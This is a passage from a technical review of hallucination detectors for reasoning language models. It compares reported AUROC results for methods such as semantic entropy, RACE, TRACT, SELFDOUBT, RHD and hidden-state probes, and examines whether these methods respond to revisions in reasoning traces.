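| DeepSeek distill, ARC-Challenge | 67.41% | 87.94% | 78.15% | 70.15% |
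| DeepSeek distill, CommonsenseQA | 59.26% | 72.38% | 73.11% | 68.34% |
| DeepSeek distill, MMLU | 54.62% | 77.36% | 71.78% | 64.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.50% | 97.67% | 85.98% | 77.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.16% | 94.96% | 79.75% | 74.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.79% | 91.57% | 79.97% | 76.07% |

Reasoning made both models more accurate but lowered the detectors' AUROC by 4 to 9 points. Cheng and colleagues argue that the reasoning text raises a model's confidence in its answer, whether right or wrong. For the DeepSeek distill on ARC-Challenge, the average entropy over the options fell by 93%, and the trace has usually named an option by the time the model answers.

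Part of the loss may come from which errors remain after reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, Llama got about 111 questions wrong when answering directly but only about 27 when reasoning step by step. If reasoning mainly fixed errors the model was already unsure about, the remaining ones would be harder to detect even if reasoning did not change the detector's signal. Cheng and colleagues show that wrong answers given after reasoning tend to have high probabilities. Comparing AUROC on a set of questions where the model made the same errors in both conditions would give a cleaner estimate of how reasoning affects the signal.

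The main experiment covers eight detectors and open-ended tasks: three sets of factual questions and one of news summaries. It labels answers as right or wrong in two ways, by comparing either their wording or their meaning with the reference. Across all combinations of model, prompt, task, detector and labelling method, reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. The results differ between the two labelling methods, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is out of 48 settings.

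| Detector | AUROC fell, labels by wording | AUROC fell, labels by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41 | 23 |
| Sharpness of internal activations | 41 | 27 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking the model | 40 | 28 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 35 | 21 |
| Hidden-state score | 26 | 27 |
| EigenScore (spread of sampled answers) | 20 | 28 |
| Attention score | 18 | 23 |

For these seven detectors, AUROC fell in 66% of the settings with labels based on wording but in only 53% with labels based on meaning, close to the 50% expected by chance. Step-by-step prompts can change an answer's wording as well as its quality, which affects the labels. On the HaluEval questions, 36.59% of Llama's step-by-step answers were correct by wording and 77.37% by meaning, so the two methods disagree on at least 40% of the answers. For direct answers, the gap was only about 10 points. Some of the apparent decline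 in detector performance may therefore come from less accurate labels.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning most harms methods based on a model's assessment of itself and that comparing samples is more robust. Their counts support this only in part. The version of SelfCheckGPT that asks the model about its own text did worse after reasoning in 68 of 96 settings, compared with 56 for the version that uses an inference model. But verbalized certainty, the other main example of self-assessment, did worse in only 42. This figure for the eighth detector is the 440 total declines minus the 398 for the seven detectors in the table. The counts also don't measure how large the declines were.

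One of their examples shows how self-assessment can fail. A model asked for Walter Matthau's first film cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" in its reasoning and then gave a wrong answer. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling did produce the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 samples in one run and 1 of 20 in another. If the other samples all gave the same wrong film, the semantic entropy would be 0.50 nats in the first run and 0.20 in the second. The score for one question can therefore depend a lot on the sampling.

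Cheng and colleagues analysed TruthfulQA separately. When they labelled the reasoning model's answers by truthfulness, AUROC fell in 20 of 24 settings, compared with 12 of 24 for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that reasoning models may be especially prone to the drop, but the evidence comes from one small reasoning model and one set of questions.

These experiments are also relevant to the RFC results. A prompt to think step by step can produce reasoning in which the model never doubts or withdraws a claim. Detectors can lose accuracy on such text too, so poor performance on a long trace doesn't by itself show that revision is the cause.

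### Why results for semantic entropy conflict

Cheng and colleagues did not test semantic entropy. It won the RFC comparison by a wide margin, but *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) found it close to guessing in most of its tests. That paper proposes a method for filtering out uninformative steps and tests older detectors for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for two small reasoning models. Perplexity here is computed only over the answer's tokens, with the full trace as context.

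| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 54.35% | 53.11% | 58.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 40.69% | 47.20% | 65.16% |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 53.76% | 51.85% | 61.78% |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-hop questions | 66.83% | 52.61% | 52.79% |
| DeepSeek distill, TruthfulQA | 49.43% | 58.54% | 52.79% |
| DeepSeek distill, maths | 51.11% | 51.81% | 65.85% |
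| DeepSeek distill, programming | 72.52% | 63.33% | 69.35% |
| DeepSeek distill, multi-hop questions | 50.13% | 50.21% | 55.13% |

Semantic entropy averages 55% here, 30 points below its RFC result, and SelfCheckGPT averages 54% instead of 71%. Perplexity beat semantic entropy in six of the eight tests, although it needs only one response. Cheng and colleagues similarly observed that more advanced detectors often fail to beat perplexity once a model reasons before answering.

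Lu and colleagues' choice of cases probably favoured semantic entropy. Both control groups contain only questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in all five attempts, while according to one description of the Type II procedure, a question could qualify as hallucinated because its answers were *inconsistent*. The labels therefore depended partly on agreement between samples. Fang and colleagues instead labelled one answer per question by whether it was correct, regardless of how much other samples agreed with it.

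That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1's Type I answers were consistently wrong and should have had low entropy. But if the smaller model generated the detector's samples, it may have given twenty different dates for an old RFC for which DeepSeek-R1 always gave the same wrong date. Its samples may have agreed more often on "why" questions. Semantic entropy would then separate recall questions from "why" questions, which in this dataset is nearly the same as separating hallucinated responses from sound ones. Fang and colleagues drew right and wrong answers from the same question sets, so a detector there can't rely on the type of question.

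The two teams also ran different procedures under the same name. Lu and colleagues used the claim-by-claim version for long texts. With 50 claims, three questions per claim and 20 samples per question, it would require 3,000 sampled answers for one response. Fang and colleagues used an earlier version that samples several responses to the original question. Their run on the roughly 204 questions in the TruthfulQA test set took 1,141 seconds. That is less than six seconds per question, compared with up to two hours for one RFC response. As in the Canberra example, the claim-by-claim version can detect uncertainty about a withdrawn claim, which the earlier version misses if it compares only the final answers.

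Agreement on a wrong answer is a particular risk on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In maths, the step that groups answers by meaning could also fail, because an inference model trained on ordinary sentences may not recognise that two expressions are equal. It would then count one right answer as several different ones. That would lower the AUROC, possibly below 50%, but Fang and colleagues don't report checking for this.

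Chance may also account for some of the 40.69%. The maths test set has 140 problems, so an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about five points if half the answers are wrong, and more if errors are rarer. Labelling is another source of difference. Fang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B compare each answer with a reference and counted answers that omitted the required information as hallucinations. If a model declined to answer a question every time, its responses would therefore be labelled hallucinations despite having zero entropy.

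The choice of model matters just as much. On the multi-hop questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 66.83% for Qwen3-8B and 50.13% for the DeepSeek distill. On programming, the order was reversed, with 53.76% for Qwen3-8B and 72.52% for the distill. A ranking of detectors from one model and one dataset, such as the RFC ranking, could be quite different for another model and dataset.

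## Detectors that read the text of the reasoning

Samples can agree on an answer even when their reasoning is false or inconsistent. In an example from *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a small DeepSeek distill answered a multi-hop question four times. Three of the answers mention New York City, but the traces take different routes to it and make unsupported claims. A detector that compares only the answers would detect few problems. Wang and colleagues therefore built RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), which also compares the reasoning.

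### How RACE scores a response

Like SelfCheckGPT, RACE compares one main response, generated at temperature 0, with several others sampled at temperature 1. For each response, a separate 8-billion-parameter model, the extractor, reads the question, the trace and the final answer, and writes a short list of the steps that lead to that answer. RACE then computes four scores, which should all be higher for hallucinated answers.

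1. *Reasoning consistency.* An inference model estimates how likely each extracted step is to contradict the steps from each sample. A step counts for more if the answer's tokens attend to it strongly. Suppose two steps have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and average contradiction probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. The score is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.
2. *Answer uncertainty.* This is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex. It groups the sampled answers by similarity and reduces a group's share if its members are not very alike.
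3. *Fit of reasoning to answer.* RACE gives the extracted steps of the main response to the extractor and measures its average token entropy over each sampled answer. The entropy is low if the steps point clearly to those answers.
4. *Coherence.* This is the share of named entities in the full trace that are missing from the extracted steps.

The first three scores come from an identity in information theory, H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q). Given the question Q, the joint uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus the information they share. RACE adds the four scores with equal weights, but they don't have equal influence because they are on different scales.

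Wang and colleagues tested RACE on six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations, with scores from 72% to 91%. On average, it scored 3.7 points higher than SINdex, which uses only the answers. Computing RACE took about 50% longer than generating a single response. Ordinary semantic entropy averaged only 59% on the five models where they could run it, which is much closer to Fang and colleagues' results than to the 85% in the RFC audit.

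The paper's experiments don't test the abstract's claim that RACE can detect hallucinations "even when the final answer appears correct". Another model labelled each case by comparing the final answer with a reference, so a right answer with false reasoning counted as free of hallucination. Flagging such a case would have lowered a detector's AUROC.

### Does RACE discard withdrawn claims?

Wang and colleagues designed the extractor to leave out withdrawn claims. They trained it on summaries by a larger model, which they had told to pick out the steps that lead to the answer, "ignoring irrelevant exploration or backtracking steps". They kept a summary only if the larger model could reach the same answer from it and an inference model judged that the trace supported every step. They don't report how many withdrawn claims the extractor still includes.

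In the Canberra trace, the extractor should keep steps 1, 2 and 6, and drop both the claim about Sydney and the doubt about it. Only the coherence score would then reflect the mention of Sydney. If the trace names five entities (Australia, Canberra, Parliament, 1927 and Sydney) and the extracted steps name the first four, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. But the score would also be 0.2 if the model had decided in step 5 that Sydney was right, because the extractor would still drop the claim as irrelevant to the answer.

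Discarding this material seems to help. When Wang and colleagues applied the reasoning-consistency score to full traces on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, its AUROC averaged 62% over five models, compared with 77% on the extracted steps. This is some evidence that extraction makes a detector more robust to revision. However, extraction also removes repetition and makes the text much shorter, and an inference model built for pairs of sentences may handle long inputs badly.

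The coherence score is the only one that could use discarded material as evidence, but it adds very little to RACE. Alone, it had an AUROC of 51% to 57% on HotpotQA, and removing it from RACE lowered performance by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Counting entities is a crude way to measure revision, since a model can doubt "1927" five times without naming a new entity. The share of steps in abandoned branches, which predicted errors in Feng and colleagues' experiments, might work better.

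The experiments also left out some of the traces in which revision matters most. Wang and colleagues capped the main responses at 2,048 tokens and excluded reasoning-model responses that hadn't reached an answer within that limit.

### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

SINdex alone achieves most of RACE's performance, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector is assessing the reasoning. Zollicoffer and colleagues devised two tests to check whether it is. FORCE replaces the final answer of every response with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

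Suppose a model has to say how many years Australia's Parliament sat in Melbourne, and writes the following:

1. Parliament opened in Melbourne in 1903.
2. It moved to Canberra in 1927.
3. That makes 24 years.
4. Final Answer: 24

The right answer is 26, because Parliament opened in 1901. FORCE changes line 4 to "Final Answer: 26", while REMOVE deletes it. The trace keeps its original label in both tests, so it still counts as hallucinated even when it ends with the right number. A second trace that starts from 1901 and reaches 26 still counts as sound. A detector that assesses the reasoning should give the first trace a higher risk score than the second in both tests, because line 1 is still false.

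Zollicoffer and colleagues ran the tests on five models, with ten sampled responses per question. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBH-Tracking, in which people swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MATH-500
- CausalT5K, in which the model judges causal claims, here about the environment and climate

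They compared eight detectors, including RACE and a new one of their own, TRACT. The table gives some of the AUROCs for these two.

| Benchmark and model | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking, Gemma-3-27B | 76.17% | 54.67% | 77.03% | 77.03% |
| BBH-Tracking, Nemotron-30B | 27.56% | 76.16% | 84.05% | 84.05% |
| BBH-Tracking, Nova Pro | 40.91% | 46.64% | 44.59% | 44.59% |
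| GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3-27B | 24.28% | 59.01% | 73.93% | 73.93% |
| MATH-500, Gemma-3-27B | 36.88% | 70.02% | 79.68% | 79.63% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3-70B | 63.98% | 75.94% | 67.46% | 75.60% |
| CausalT5K, gpt-oss-120b | 60.00% | 55.72% | 70.34% | 70.34% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, RACE's AUROC averaged 53% under FORCE and 60% under REMOVE, and in seven of them the two results differed by more than ten points. Chance can't explain the largest differences. On GPQA Diamond, RACE's two results for Gemma are 35 points apart. That benchmark has 198 questions, so an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about four points if half the answers are wrong.

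The 24.28% means RACE gave the sound case the higher risk score in about three-quarters of the pairs. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't explain why RACE gets the order backwards. The extractor may be responsible, because it looks for steps that lead to whatever answer it receives. Given a wrong trace and the right answer, it might write short, consistent reasoning for that answer that never appeared in the trace.

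Zollicoffer and colleagues also revealed the responses one step at a time to see when each detector's score changed. RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared. This fits its design, since the extractor needs an answer to identify which steps matter.

### TRACT

TRACT uses simple counts from the text of the ten samples and needs no second model. It has eleven features in three groups.

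| Group | Raises the risk score | Lowers the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | More question marks per step; more words per step; more steps that are no longer than the previous one | |
| Structure | Hedging that increases through the trace; a sample with very many steps; step lengths that become more irregular | More steps containing a colon; a long longest step |
| Content | Samples that use different words at the midpoint or in the last step; neighbouring steps that name the same entity | |

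These choices are based on the idea that a bad trace wanders instead of settling. For example, colons count in a trace's favour because they often introduce a list or a set of cases. TRACT puts the features on a common scale and adds them up with fixed weights of equal size within each group.

TRACT gives the coherence and content groups less weight when the steps read like ordinary prose, where a question may be part of a careful explanation. It multiplies both groups by 1 − exp(−(w − 28)² ÷ 100), where w is the average number of words per step. The multiplier is about 0.98 for steps of 8 words, 0.63 for steps of 18 words and 0 for steps of 28 words.

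The hedging feature is the slope of a line fitted to the number of hedging words in each step. Step 6 of the Canberra trace states the answer, so TRACT removes it. In the other five steps, the only hedging word is "Maybe" in step 4. With positions running from 0.2 to 1, the slope is 0.5, which counts as a sign of error. Adding two steps without hedging words after step 5 would put "Maybe" in the middle and lower the slope to 0. The slope therefore depends on when the model expresses doubt and does not measure what the model does about it.

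Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in measured uncertainty, which fell more steeply in traces that ended in a right answer. Uncertainty profiles predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 80.7%, and profiles of only the first few hundred tokens reached 80.1%. At least on those tasks, much of the signal is available before a long trace has had room for many revisions.

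TRACT's AUROC under FORCE averaged 67% and ranged from 44.59% to 84.05%. Both extremes come from BBH-Tracking, so TRACT's performance depends heavily on the model. On MATH-500, the content features alone reached 80.3%, so most of TRACT's signal for maths seems to come from whether the samples use the same words.

Combining TRACT with another detector raised its AUROC by 5.4 to 20.0 points, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they use whichever of seven partner detectors did best on each benchmark. When the partner is always exact-match repetition (how often the samples give the identical answer), the gains are 2.8 to 20.0 points. Both ranges compare the combination with TRACT alone, so they measure what the partner adds to TRACT. Measuring what reading the trace adds to an answer-based detector would require comparing the combination with that detector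 alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues also fitted the combinations to labelled examples, which TRACT alone doesn't need.

### What FORCE and REMOVE can establish

Some of the results follow from how the tests work. FORCE gives all ten samples for a question the same answer. Exact-match repetition and a rescaled version of semantic entropy therefore give every question the same score, so every pair is a tie and both detectors get exactly 50% in all 20 combinations. This confirms that they use only the answers, which was already clear from their definitions.

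The semantic-entropy score reached 77.40% and 79.72% for two models on MATH-500 under REMOVE. Zollicoffer and colleagues take the rise from 50% as a sign that the detector responds to how the answer appears. A simpler explanation is that FORCE left no differences to measure, while REMOVE left parts of the responses that the detector could compare.

TRACT's stability also comes partly from its design, because TRACT removes answer announcements before computing its features. On BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K, its AUROC under both tests is identical to that on the unedited traces for all five models. On MATH-500, the AUROC does change. For gpt-oss-120b, it falls from 81.32% on unedited traces to 69.35% under FORCE and 69.73% under REMOVE, a drop of nearly 12 points that comparing only FORCE with REMOVE would miss. Editing the announcements couldn't change TRACT's score if its filter caught all of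 them, so it probably missed some.

Neither test removes the answer from the reasoning. In the Melbourne example, line 3 still contains "24 years" after REMOVE deletes line 4. TRACT compares the words in the last remaining step across samples, so on questions like this it may be measuring agreement about the answer.

FORCE can also make detection easier. It puts "26" directly after "That makes 24 years" in the wrong trace, but leaves the right trace consistent. A detector that only checked whether the last two lines matched could do very well under FORCE without assessing whether Parliament opened in 1903. A high score under FORCE is therefore weak evidence that a detector assesses the reasoning, but a large change in score between the two tests is good evidence that its output depends on how the answer is presented.

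Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't prove that a detector verifies the steps. Some systems do try to verify them, including VeryTrace, which is described in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026). VeryTrace converts a trace into a formal structure, checks its calculations, dependencies and conclusion, and leaves the rest to a second model.

The traces in these tests probably contain little revision. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3-70B and Nova Pro are ordinary chat models that wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to. For CausalT5K, the prompt specified the five steps. All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps the output fairly predictable, and stopped at 2,048 tokens. The paper doesn't report how often the models corrected or dropped a claim. The tests can reveal that a detector depends on the final answer, but a detector could pass both tests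 and still fail on a trace with many withdrawn claims.

### Words of doubt as a detector

TRACT counts hedging words alongside ten other features. Other researchers have tested hedging words alone, and the results depend on where the words appear. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedging in models' answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 56%, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

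Counting hedges in the trace also gives a detector only a weak signal of whether the answer is correct. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) measured the share of sentences with a hedging word in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On competition maths, this share had a correlation with accuracy of −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.04, the latter not statistically significant. In the median trace, about 20% of sentences had a hedging word on the exam, compared with about 10% on the maths problems. Hedging may therefore be a better indicator of how hard a set of questions is than of which answers in it are wrong.

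Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, get better results by also counting words for checking, such as "verify" and "let me check". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = hedging expressions ÷ (checking expressions + 1).

A trace with four hedges has a ratio of 4 if it contains no checks and 1 if it contains three. The method assumes that checking resolves doubt. Because models differ in vocabulary, it builds a list of expressions for each model from 90 unlabelled traces. The full SELFDOUBT score combines a low ratio with high stated confidence.

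Pandey and colleagues tested the method on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four of the models supplied full traces, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) supplied only summaries. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Signal | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 75.09% | 76.74% | 72.88% |
| Trace length | 69.59% | 67.38% | 72.55% |
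| Stated confidence | 74.53% | 74.75% | 74.24% |
| Ratio and confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 78.95% | 79.84% | 77.77% |
| Length and confidence | 77.54% | 76.59% | 78.80% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 74.07% | 75.66% | 71.95% |

The ratio did as well as semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. On full traces, pairing it with stated confidence also worked better than pairing length with confidence, by a statistically significant margin, but this advantage disappeared on summaries. The full-trace result suggests that words of doubt and checking can carry information that length doesn't, unlike the hedging counts in Althoubi's test. A stricter test would add the ratio to a detector that already used both length and confidence.

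Traces with no hedges ended in a correct answer 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. They made up a quarter of all traces, ranging from 0.9% for Gemini to 53.3% for Claude. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 apparent errors in this group and attributed 46 of them to wrong answer keys, grading problems or ambiguous questions. This raised their estimate to 99.4%, which is probably too high because they didn't check the 1,330 answers marked as right for mistakes. Traces with no hedges are also likely to be short and to answer easy questions.

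The ratio comes closer to measuring revision than a count of hedges does, but it doesn't reflect the outcome of a check. "Let me check. Yes, Sydney" and "Let me check. No, Melbourne" lower it equally. Pandey and colleagues note that a model could insert such phrases without checking anything, and that they haven't tested how changes of style affect the score. They also leave open whether patterns of revision would add information to it.

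### Changing only the reflection

FORCE and REMOVE edit the answer but not the reasoning. To test whether a detector responds to revision, researchers would need to edit only the reflective passages, keep the answer and the length fixed, and check whether the score changes.

For detectors with simple formulas, we can work out part of the result by hand. The table shows three such edits to the Canberra trace. We assume here that "Maybe" is the only hedge, "let me check" is the only checking expression, and RACE's extractor keeps only steps 1, 2 and 6.

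| Version of the trace | RACE, coherence score | TRACT, hedging slope | Hedge-to-verify ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: step 5 drops the Sydney claim | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step 5 says that Sydney is right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step 5 drops the claim but begins "Let me check" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps 3 to 5 only restate steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores change when the doubt disappears, but none changes when the model keeps the false claim instead of dropping it, so they fail the test of claim tracking on this example. RACE's other three scores and TRACT's comparisons between samples are harder to predict, so we would need an experiment to find out how the complete detectors behave.

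A good experiment would need several versions of each trace. One would replace the reflective passages with neutral text of the same length. Another would reverse their outcome, so that the model keeps a claim it had dropped or drops one it had kept. A third would edit an equal amount of non-reflective text, to measure how much any edit changes the detector's output. For detectors that compare samples, the researchers would have to edit the samples as well as the main response.

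Each sense of "capture" implies a different result. A detector that is robust to revision should separate right from wrong answers equally well whether or not the traces contain withdrawn claims that don't affect the answer. One that tracks claims should change its score for the Sydney claim when step 5 changes from "no" to "yes". One that uses revision as evidence should lose more AUROC when neutral text replaces the reflection than it does after the control edit. A change in the score wouldn't be enough to show this, since the score could move by the same amount for right and wrong answers.

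Tools for finding the passages already exist. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting the steps of a trace into successful repairs, unsuccessful repairs and exploration of other strategies. A step counts as a repair only if it sets out to check an earlier result, so the word "wait" alone doesn't qualify. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels where a model verifies a step, reflects on its work or makes an assumption. In its data, explicit corrections raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. Deleting a correction would therefore often leave an error in the trace, and a detector might react to that error rather than to the missing reflection. The experiment should include reflections that only confirm a true claim, because removing them leaves the trace's claims unchanged.

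Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a hallucination detector. Yoon and colleagues came closest when they removed the alternatives and backtracking from traces, but they measured the effect on the model's stated confidence, and their edits also changed parts of the traces other than the reflection.

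## Detectors that use the model's internal states

None of the text-based scores changed when the model kept its claim about Sydney instead of dropping it. The model's hidden states probably do differ between the two versions, but a detector still has to turn that difference into a useful score.

Some detectors follow the model's hidden states through the whole trace and score it as it develops. Others discard most of the steps and judge the answer from the rest. Researchers report good results for both approaches, which is puzzling if the discarded steps are the ones that show how the model revised its claims.

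### The Reasoning Score

Sun, Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a model's early layers mostly pass information along, while its later layers do most of the reasoning (*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, 2025; conference version, *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). They take it as a sign of deep reasoning if the late layers still change what the model is about to write, and as a sign of shallow pattern-matching if those layers change it very little.

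To measure the change, they use a technique called the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then compare each chosen late layer's probabilities, q, with the final layer's probabilities, p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q ln(q ÷ m),

where m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A step's Reasoning Score is the average divergence over the chosen layers and the step's tokens.

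Suppose a late layer gives "Sydney" and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the final layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence between the two layers is about 0.10. If the late layer had already given them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence would be about 0.0005. Real scores are much smaller than 0.10, so Sun and colleagues multiply them by 100,000 for display.

They checked the score on maths problems with an irrelevant clause added, such as a remark that some of the apples are small in a question about how many apples there are. GPT-4o marked the steps in which the clause misled the model. These steps had significantly lower Reasoning Scores than the others, as expected if the model was matching patterns there. But a step about an irrelevant clause probably repeats words from the question. Repeated words are easy to predict, so the late layers might have little left to change for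 that reason alone. Comparing these steps with steps that repeat *relevant* parts of the question would help rule this out.

### What "incorrect backtracking" measures

The detector built on the score is called RHD (Reasoning Hallucination Detection). It adds up four quantities, each with its own weight:

- the average Reasoning Score over the trace
- how much the score fluctuates in the early steps
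- how strongly late steps attend to early steps with abnormal scores
- how closely the score rises and falls with perplexity.

Fluctuation is the standard deviation of the early scores divided by their mean. For example, scores of 2, 2, 3 and 1 give 0.35, while 1, 5, 1 and 1 have the same mean but give 0.87. In Sun and colleagues' data, hallucinated traces fluctuated significantly more than truthful ones on maths, science and multi-hop questions.

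The attention measure, called "incorrect backtracking", is based on which earlier steps the late steps attend to, although the name sounds like a model going back on a claim. For each late step, the detector finds the earlier steps that receive the most attention and computes the share with abnormal Reasoning Scores, meaning scores in the lowest quarter for that trace or above a high threshold. If a late step attends most to five earlier steps and two have abnormal scores, it gets 0.4.

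This calculation doesn't account for whether the earlier steps are true or whether the late step relies on them or rejects them. In the Canberra trace, a late step would probably attend to step 3 whether it relied on the Sydney claim or rejected it. A low score doesn't mean a step is false either, since even a trace without errors has a lowest quarter. The attention measure was higher in hallucinated traces, so it can help predict wrong answers, but it can't track withdrawn claims.

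The last quantity is meant to detect "overthinking", in which a model revises something that was already right. Steps with higher Reasoning Scores usually have lower perplexity, but Sun and colleagues found an exception in three-step sequences where the score jumped above 4 at the third step. These third steps had higher perplexity than steps in stable sequences. According to GPT-4o, the second step was often correct and the third introduced an error. RHD therefore treats a positive correlation between score and perplexity as a sign of overthinking.

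They conclude that very high scores reliably signal overthinking. However, all the sequences with jumps came from hallucinated traces, and all the stable ones came from truthful traces. The comparison therefore leaves out jumps in truthful traces, which might be successful corrections. A detector that uses revision as evidence has to distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones.

The formula's weights also cannot be negative, so a higher average Reasoning Score can only raise the risk score, even though a high Reasoning Score is supposed to indicate genuine reasoning.

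### How well RHD predicts errors

Sun and colleagues tested RHD on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table compares RHD with a detector that uses only trace length. "Best of several" is the share of questions for which a detector ranked a truthful trace first among several.

| Model and questions | RHD, AUROC | Length, AUROC | RHD, best of several | Length, best of several |
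|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 79.78% | 53.51% | 65.91% | 43.18% |
| 7B, science | 65.28% | 55.10% | 62.07% | 57.93% |
| 7B, multi-hop | 73.61% | 58.15% | 76.60% | 51.06% |
| 14B, maths | 72.92% | 51.84% | 36.92% | 28.17% |
| 14B, science | 76.49% | 58.14% | 66.67% | 53.45% |
| 14B, multi-hop | 72.55% | 59.71% | 57.85% | 47.11% |

RHD beat trace length in every comparison, so its signals capture more than the number of tokens. Its lead was small when the task was to choose among the 7-billion-parameter model's science traces. On those traces, GPT-4o, used as a critic that reads only the text, also had an AUROC of 70.45%, higher than RHD's.

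RHD did much worse when other researchers ran it. Fang and colleagues used the official code on Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distill, and RHD's AUROC averaged 61% over eight tests. One of their question sets copies the design of Sun and colleagues' multi-hop set, and RHD scored 58% and 63% on it with the two models. The models and the other question sets differed from those in the original tests, so RHD's weights or thresholds may need adjusting for each model.

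Some evidence from training suggests that the Reasoning Score measures something useful. Sun and colleagues trained a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a reward that included the score. The model answered 41.4% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, compared with 35.9% after the same training without that reward. But the difference is only about 11 of 198 questions, and a benefit from training doesn't show that the score can identify a particular false claim.

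### A score for every sentence

RHD gives a finished trace one score, whereas the streaming detector from Lu, Pan and colleagues gives scores while the model is still writing. The streaming detector uses a probe trained on their step labels, which mark each sentence as right or wrong.

They first had to decide how to represent a sentence. A common approach is to average the hidden states of all the tokens so far, but this dilutes anything new. If a model has written 980 tokens and then adds a 20-token correction, the correction makes up only 2% of the average. The streaming detector therefore uses only the tokens of the current sentence and gives more weight to the later ones. In a sentence of L tokens, the weight of token j is proportional to

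exp((j − 1) ÷ (L − 1)).

For a sentence of five tokens, the weights are about 11%, 15%, 19%, 24% and 31%. The last token always counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Earlier sentences still matter, since each token's hidden state depends on them.

The table compares this probe with three others trained on the same labels. SAPLMA feeds averaged hidden states into a small neural network. TTPD searches the hidden states for a direction that represents truth regardless of whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

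| AUROC for wrong sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 60.44% | 57.51% | 68.32% |
| SAPLMA | 82.83% | 82.04% | 90.93% |
| Average of all tokens so far | 82.27% | 80.95% | 90.38% |
| Weighted current sentence | 87.83% | 86.70% | 93.27% |

These are high figures for individual sentences. Most of the performance seems to come from training on labelled sentences, since SAPLMA is only 2 to 5 points behind. The gap is smallest for the DeepSeek distill, the only reasoning model of the three, where it is about as large as the reported variation between results.

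Hidden states seem to contain information that token probabilities don't. On Llama, a probe that used 32 statistics of the token probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, had an AUROC of 74.68%. A probe that used only the hidden state of each sentence's last token had an AUROC of 85.54%.

It's less clear what information the probe uses from the hidden states. It did best on the middle layers, but even layer 2 gave 82.66% on Llama and 89.92% on the DeepSeek distill. The model has done little processing by layer 2, so the probe may be relying partly on wording or other surface features. Lu, Pan and colleagues suggest that combining several tokens explains the good results from early layers. Training a classifier on the text alone would help distinguish these explanations.

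The probe also became less accurate later in the trace. On Llama, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to about 0.82 in the last. With a fixed cut-off, the probe caught about a third of wrong sentences early on and over 80% late, while about three-quarters of its flags were correct throughout. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that about 14% of early sentences were wrong, compared with about 56% of late ones. The higher catch rate therefore doesn't mean that the probe got better at distinguishing correct sentences from wrong ones. Corrections come after the claims they correct, so this late decline is a particular problem for detecting revision.

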